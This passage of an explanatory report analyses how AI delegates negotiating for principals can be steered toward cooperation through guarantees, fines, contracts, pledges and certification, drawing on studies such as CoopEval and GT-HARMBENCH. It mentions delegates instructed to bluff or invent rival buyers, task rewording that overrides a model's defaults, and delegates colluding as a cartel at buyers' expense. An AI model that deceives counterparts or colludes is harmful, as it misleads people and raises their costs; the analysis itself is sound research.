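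The prosocial agent therefore keeps hunting stag when a selfish one would have given up. Its partner learns that hunting stag pays off, and both end up with 2 instead of 1. The prosocial agent earns more in the long run even though it wasn't trying to maximise its own reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that in two-player stag hunts, making either agent more prosocial enlarges the range of starting beliefs that lead both to hunt stag. If one agent gives its partner's reward enough weight, both hunting stag is the only stable outcome.

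The effect was weaker in larger groups. When five agents each played with all the others, one prosocial agent made little difference. It helped much more at the centre of a star-shaped network, where everyone else played only with it. In another five-player game, where the result depended on whoever made the least effort, the agents coordinated poorly even when all of them were prosocial. One considerate delegate in a large market probably won't help its principal much in this way, because it barely changes what others should expect.

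The researchers also trained agents in simple video games. In one, picking a young plant gave the picker 1 point, while picking a mature plant gave both agents 2 points. A single prosocial agent helped, because its partner could easily discover that waiting earned more points. In another game, a stag chased the nearest agent, and both agents had to step on it together to catch it. One prosocial agent helped little in this game, because the two rarely caught the stag by chance and so had little opportunity to learn that it was worthwhile.

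Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent if the game, or part of it, is a social dilemma instead of a stag hunt. They also say that selfish play is better when the partner doesn't adapt enough. If Ben never changes his self-serving delegate and the delegate doesn't learn, Ana gains nothing by setting an example.

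## Matching the remedy to the game

One principal who sets an example will rarely move a large market. A remedy usually has to come from someone with more reach, such as a marketplace, a provider or a government. The right remedy depends on greed (T − R) and fear (P − S):

1. Check that R is greater than P. If it isn't, principals have nothing to gain from considerate delegates.
2. If greed is positive, change the payoffs or the delegates on offer. Reassurance won't be enough on its own.
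3. If greed is negative and fear is positive, change what principals expect of each other, or cover the loss they are afraid of.
4. If both are negative, the considerate delegate already pays best, and principals only have to find that out.

### What a guarantor would have to pay

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, worked out what it costs an outsider to steer a game. The outsider, here called the guarantor, can only promise payments that depend on what the players do. It can't ban a choice, fine anyone or rewrite the rules. The payments are meant to make the desired choice at least as good as the alternative in every case and better in some, so that no player has to guess what the others will do.

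Some of these promises cost the guarantor nothing. In one of their examples, two users each pick a fast or a slow service, and sharing either one halves its value. The guarantor promises to pay the first user 10 if both pick the fast service, and the second user 10 if both pick the slow one. Whatever the other does, the first user now does best on the fast service and the second on the slow one. They therefore choose different services, and the guarantor pays nothing.

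The lowest possible cost of bringing about an outcome is the sum, across players, of the most each could gain by departing from it alone. An outcome therefore costs nothing to bring about exactly when it is already an equilibrium. For a pair of considerate delegates, the cost is T − R per principal if greed is positive, and zero otherwise.

In Ana and Ben's prisoner's dilemma, the guarantor has to pay each of them 2 per deal, or 4 in total, for as long as the arrangement lasts. Before those payments, moving from two self-serving delegates to two considerate ones raises each principal's payoff by 2, so the payments equal the entire gain from cooperation. In the assurance game, the guarantor promises slightly more than 1 to anyone whose considerate delegate meets a self-serving one. That promise lifts S just above P and makes the considerate delegate dominant, and the guarantor pays nothing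 once both principals have one.

All of this assumes that principals believe the guarantor and respond at once. If they respond gradually, a promise that costs nothing in equilibrium can still cost the guarantor money before the market gets there. For example, if an assurance market starts with only self-serving delegates and a tenth of principals reconsider each month, claims peak at about 0.5 per deal after seven months and take about three years to fall below 0.05.

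The guarantor must also be able to see what each principal chose, which is harder with delegates than with services. Ana could run a bluffing delegate, describe it as considerate, and claim compensation after a bad deal with another bluffer.

### A bonus can leave a stag hunt behind

If the guarantor in the prisoner's dilemma pays Ana and Ben 2.1 each only when both delegates are considerate, R rises to 5.1, just above T. Greed is then −0.1, while fear is still 1. The game becomes an assurance game with a critical share of 91 per cent. In a market full of self-serving delegates, nobody would collect the bonus, so nobody would have a reason to switch.

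The guarantor could raise the bonus above 3, which would bring the critical share below one half, but a market of self-serving delegates would still not switch. It is much cheaper to keep the bonus at 2.1 and also promise 1.1 to anyone whose considerate delegate meets a self-serving one. The considerate delegate is then dominant, and the second promise costs nothing once everyone has switched.

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained software agents on a version of the Coin Game in which a coin of an agent's own colour is worth 1 to it and a coin of the other colour 0.2. An outside payer recommended moves and rewarded the agents for following them. The researchers required payments that made following the recommendation best for each agent whatever the other did. In theory, it would have been enough to make cooperation one equilibrium and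 assume that the agents would settle on it, but the researchers saw no reason to expect that of agents that learn independently.

The payments were just over 30 per cent of the agents' total reward. Agents trained from scratch under this scheme came close to the highest possible total reward and followed the recommendations in 80 to 90 per cent of situations. A simpler scheme, which paid out the same proportion of reward without targeting particular moves, did much worse because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others.

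### Fines, liability and contracts

A government can fine the owners of self-serving delegates instead of rewarding everyone else. In Ana and Ben's dilemma, a fine above 2 on every self-serving delegate makes choosing a considerate one the dominant strategy. If inspectors catch only one offender in ten, the fine has to exceed 20.

A fine too low to remove both greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) may still change the game. If greed is 2 and fear is 1, a fine between 1 and 2 removes only fear, which gives chicken. With payoffs of T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, a fine of 1.5 removes greed and leaves fear at 0.5, which gives an assurance game with a critical share of one half. The authority would then still need to persuade people that others will comply.

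Under liability, the money goes to the victim. If Ana has to repay Ben's whole loss from being exploited (R − S = 3), she keeps 2 instead of 5 and he ends up with 3, so greed becomes −1 and fear −2. Full liability makes exploitation unprofitable whenever the victim loses more than the exploiter gains. But Ben has to prove his case. If he succeeds with probability p, greed is 2 − 3p, so exploitation is unprofitable only if p is above two-thirds. His chances might be that good with a cracked soundboard, which he can show to a court, but an invented rival buyer would be much harder to prove.

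#### Penalties that delegates agree themselves

Delegates could also write the penalty into a contract before they deal. In an example from *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), two players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other player 1.5, so each gets −1.5 when only one defects. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Either player can refuse to sign, but then both defect and get −2 each instead of −1. In Ana and Ben's dilemma, the transfer has to be more than 2.

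Christoffersen and colleagues prove a more general result for games in which everyone can observe the state of play. If one agent proposes a contract that the others can veto, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, then every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the highest possible total payoff.

But the proposer takes all of the gain. Ben gets 1 without a contract, so Ana can offer terms that leave him with 1 and keep 5 of the total 6, which is what she would have got by exploiting him. Allowing several agents to make proposals doesn't solve this, because the total can then fall short of the maximum. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest that designers who care about fairness limit the transfers, even if that lowers the total.

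The agents in this model are selfish and sign contracts because they gain from them. Contracts therefore work mainly by raising P, the payoff to each side when both delegates are self-serving. If two such delegates can bind each other, they could earn 3 each instead of 1. Where a contract can cover everything that matters in a deal, Ana and Ben may not need considerate delegates.

### Limiting which delegates people can choose

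A mandate would ban self-serving delegates, as Gogoll and Müller's mandatory ethics setting would ban self-serving settings in cars. A single provider can also stop offering them to its own customers. In a prisoner's dilemma, those customers will soon switch if rivals still sell self-serving delegates, because switching raises a customer's payoff from 3 to 5. In an assurance game, it may be enough for providers to make delegates considerate by default. If nine in ten users keep the default, the share of considerate delegates will stay above the critical share as long as the critical share is below 90 per cent.

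Models already behave very differently by default. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models 1,535 high-stakes stories, each built on one of six simple games. In one story, a defence minister decides whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same decision. When the same model made both decisions in the prisoner's dilemma stories, Claude 4.5 Opus reached mutual cooperation 98 per cent of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2 per cent.

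A default as cooperative as Opus's can be exploited. When Cobben and colleagues paired Opus with the other models, its rate of mutual cooperation in these stories fell by 44 percentage points, because it kept cooperating with models that defected. Opus was the best partner for 12 of the 15 models, but its own principal would often have received S. A provider that wants a considerate default to last in a prisoner's dilemma should make its cooperation conditional on the other delegate's.

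Rewording the task can also override a model's defaults. When Cobben and colleagues removed the stories and showed the models only the payoffs, the models chose mutual defection in about 91 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas. Whether Claude refused to write aggressive strategies for Willis and colleagues also depended on the scenario. A provider's rule about how its model treats the other side limits people's choice of delegate only to the extent that the rule still holds when the task is reworded.

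### Pledges, clubs and published figures

In an assurance game, people need a way to switch without having to go first. A conditional pledge, known as an assurance contract, provides one. Each principal promises to use a considerate delegate if, say, 60 per cent of the market signs the same promise, and nobody is bound if fewer do.

Suppose exactly 60 per cent sign. With the payoffs from Ana and Ben's assurance table, a signer earns 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, and someone with a self-serving delegate earns 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. So signers have no reason to break their word, and the rest have a reason to join them. If too few people sign, nobody switches, so nobody loses anything. The threshold has to be above the critical share, which is 50 per cent here.

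The same pledge fails in the prisoner's dilemma. Signers still earn 1.8, but someone with a self-serving delegate earns 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4. A pledge that takes effect only if everybody signs works better, because a principal who refuses earns 1, while one who signs earns 3 if everyone else signs too. But the pledge needs enforcement after it takes effect, and in a large market a single refusal is enough to prevent it from taking effect at all.

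Publishing the share of considerate delegates, though meant to build confidence, can backfire if the share is below the critical level. In the market where the critical share was 69 per cent and 66 per cent of delegates were considerate, an accurate announcement would give principals a reason to switch to self-serving ones. A marketplace in that position would do better to collect conditional pledges first and publish the total once it has passed the critical share.

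Principals can also start small. Suppose a few dozen people with considerate delegates form a club in a market where other delegates are self-serving, and do 70 per cent of their deals with each other. In the assurance game, each member earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. An outsider who joins with a self-serving delegate earns only 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7, so the club doesn't need to screen who joins. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same outsider would earn 3.8, so the club would have to screen.

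### Certifying delegates

The guarantor would have to know which delegates are considerate. A certificate from a trusted tester could supply this information, and it works by raising q, the probability that a considerate delegate identifies a self-serving one. In the recognition example, greed is 2 − 4q, and the guarantor would have to pay each principal a bonus of the same size. The bonus is 2 when q is 0, 1 when q is 0.25, and nothing once q reaches 0.5. Below that point, each increase of 0.1 in q saves the guarantor 0.4 per principal per deal.

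When q is above one half, the certificate turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, but the coordination problem remains. At q = 0.6, the critical share is 50 per cent. A pledge could move the market past that share, or a guarantor could promise to pay each considerate delegate's principal a little over 0.4 for every meeting with a self-serving delegate.

At q = 0.75, the critical share is 20 per cent, but it rises to 36 per cent if the principals of considerate delegates pay 0.2 per deal for certification, which lowers R to 2.8 and S to 0.55. A fee above 1 would bring back the prisoner's dilemma. A marketplace that wants considerate delegates to spread therefore has good reason to pay the fee itself or charge everyone for it.

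A useful certificate would cover the principal's instructions and the version actually running, as well as the model. A certificate for the model alone wouldn't stop Ana from instructing it to invent a rival buyer, or her provider from updating it the day after the test.

### How well the mechanisms work with language models

The calculations so far assume that delegates understand the arrangements and respond to them sensibly. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o. The models played four games in which selfish play leads to a poor outcome: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers keep undercutting each other. Every model had instructions to maximise its own points.

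The researchers played each game as it stood and then with one of four mechanisms added:

- Repetition: the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and could see the last three rounds.
- Reputation: players changed partners every round but could see a new partner's record. In one version they could also see the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Mediation: players could hand their move to a mediator whose plan was public. In a prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates for both players if both hand over their moves and defects for a player who is the only one to do so.
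- Contracts: players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

For mediation and contracts, the models wrote the proposals themselves and voted on which one to use. The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulation in which better-performing models became more common.

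| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, with partners' partners | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Every model was told to look after itself, so these figures describe interactions between self-serving delegates. They suggest that a marketplace can raise P considerably without changing the delegates' dispositions. Selection removed what little cooperation there was in the plain games, but raised cooperation close to the maximum under repetition, mediation and contracts.

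Tewolde and colleagues prove that each of these mechanisms can support cooperation in equilibrium under suitable conditions, but they note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all of them. The mechanisms therefore leave a coordination problem, much like the stag hunt that a small bonus leaves. The six models overcame this problem when they started in equal shares, but a market that starts with less capable or more suspicious delegates might not.

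Reputation did worst, which is discouraging because strangers in a large market would rely on it most. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with newcomers who had no record. Giving the models more information about the past made the results slightly worse. An online marketplace shouldn't assume that star ratings will work as well for AI delegates as they do for people.

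Contracts did best on average, but the gains were uneven. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than it would have got from full cooperation, while Claude averaged 0.56. The researchers describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. The order of the top three is also less certain than it appears from the averages, since the reported margin for repetition is ±0.14.

The researchers also tested a stag hunt, a game where players only need reassurance that the others will cooperate. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to reach the better equilibrium without help. Contracts had worked best in the dilemmas, but they were the only mechanism that didn't fix this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, possibly because they were too complicated for weaker models.

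#### Telling a model that a mechanism exists

The models in *GT-HARMBENCH* also had trouble with both kinds of game. They reached the best total outcome in 47 per cent of the prisoner's dilemmas and 57 per cent of the stag hunts, compared with 61 per cent of all the stories. In about 19 per cent of the stag hunts, both sides took the safe option. Most of the remaining stag hunt failures would have been mismatches, in which one side took the risk and the other didn't.

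Cobben and colleagues then tried five interventions on six of the models. Without any intervention, these models had reached the best outcome 62 per cent of the time. Telling a model that the other side had signed a binding contract to cooperate raised that rate by 3 percentage points, the smallest gain, while using a mediator raised it by 31 points, the largest.

These interventions were sentences added to the story. Nobody moved any money or enforced any contract. The mediator only recommended the cooperative choice and called it the best one overall, so its success may mainly show that models follow advice from someone described as a respected expert. In *CoopEval*, by contrast, the mediator made the moves itself.

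The payoffs help explain the weak result for contracts. In these stories, the contract bound only the other side. If Ana knows that Ben is bound to cooperate, her best reply is to cooperate in a stag hunt but to defect in a prisoner's dilemma or in chicken. In the chicken stories, both sides crashed 6 per cent of the time without any remedy. This rose to 38 per cent when each model read that the other side had signed a contract to swerve, and to 26 per cent when it read a message promising the same. An average over six games can hide the fact that a remedy works well in one game and does harm in another.

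### What a wrong diagnosis costs

A guarantor may not know which of Ana and Ben's two tables describes the market. It could pay compensation of 1.1 to anyone whose considerate delegate meets a self-serving one, pay each principal a bonus of 2.1 when both delegates are considerate, or do both.

| Offer | If the game is a prisoner's dilemma | If the game is an assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation only | Chicken: about 5% of delegates end up considerate, at a cost of 0.1 per deal | Considerate is dominant, at no lasting cost |
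| Bonus only | Assurance game with a critical share of 91% | Critical share falls from 50% to 24%, at a cost of 4.2 per deal if both sides switch |
| Both | Considerate is dominant, at a cost of 4.2 per deal | Considerate is dominant, at a needless cost of 4.2 per deal |

If people treat an assurance game as a prisoner's dilemma, they either waste up to 4.2 on every deal or give up on cooperation, in which case each principal in a self-serving market keeps getting 1 rather than 3. The guarantor loses less if people treat a prisoner's dilemma as an assurance game, but the last people to keep a pledge would get close to 0 while everyone else gets 1.

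When the diagnosis is uncertain, it seems best to start with compensation. It is enough on its own in an assurance game, and in a self-serving market it costs little if the game is a prisoner's dilemma. It also helps to tell the two games apart, because the considerate share should keep rising towards 100 per cent in an assurance game but stall at around 5 per cent in a prisoner's dilemma. A stall could also mean that principals don't believe the promise of compensation, so the guarantor should pay the first claims quickly and publicly before drawing any conclusion. If the share still doesn't move, the next step is a bonus, a fine or better certification.

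The order matters less if the market already has many considerate delegates and the guarantor suspects a prisoner's dilemma. Claims could then reach 0.55 per deal while those delegates disappear, so a cap on total payouts would be sensible. A mandate would work in either game, but it needs inspectors in a prisoner's dilemma and removes people's choice in both.

Ana can protect herself even while others disagree about which game this is. She could use a tit-for-tat delegate with people she expects to meet again and, for a single deal with a stranger, a delegate that cooperates only with certified counterparts.

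### Cooperation against third parties

Each of these remedies could also help a cartel. Tewolde and colleagues warn that cooperation between agents that disregard everyone else can amount to collusion, and they recommend caution in applying their results.

In the quantity contest between two firms, for example, the theorem proved by Christoffersen and colleagues implies that delegates free to sign any contract would maximise the firms' joint profit. They would sell a total of 1/2 at a price of 1/2, as a monopolist would. In the units of the earlier table, the firms' combined profit would rise from 144 with two aggressive delegates to 225, while the buyers' surplus would fall from 288 to 112.5.

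Cooperation can also be good for outsiders. In one of the prisoner's dilemmas in *GT-HARMBENCH*, two medical researchers each decide whether to respect informed consent or to pressure patients into joining a trial. The patients aren't players in the game, but they are safer if the researchers cooperate. The principals' four payoffs don't include effects on outsiders, so anyone who wants to promote cooperation has to work out those effects before choosing a remedy.

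A marketplace could decide which cooperation between delegates to allow by looking at who is cooperating with whom. If Ana's delegate and Ben's agree to be open about defects and budgets, Ana and Ben both gain and nobody else loses. If Ana's delegate makes an equally considerate agreement with the delegates of other piano sellers to keep prices up, Ben pays more.
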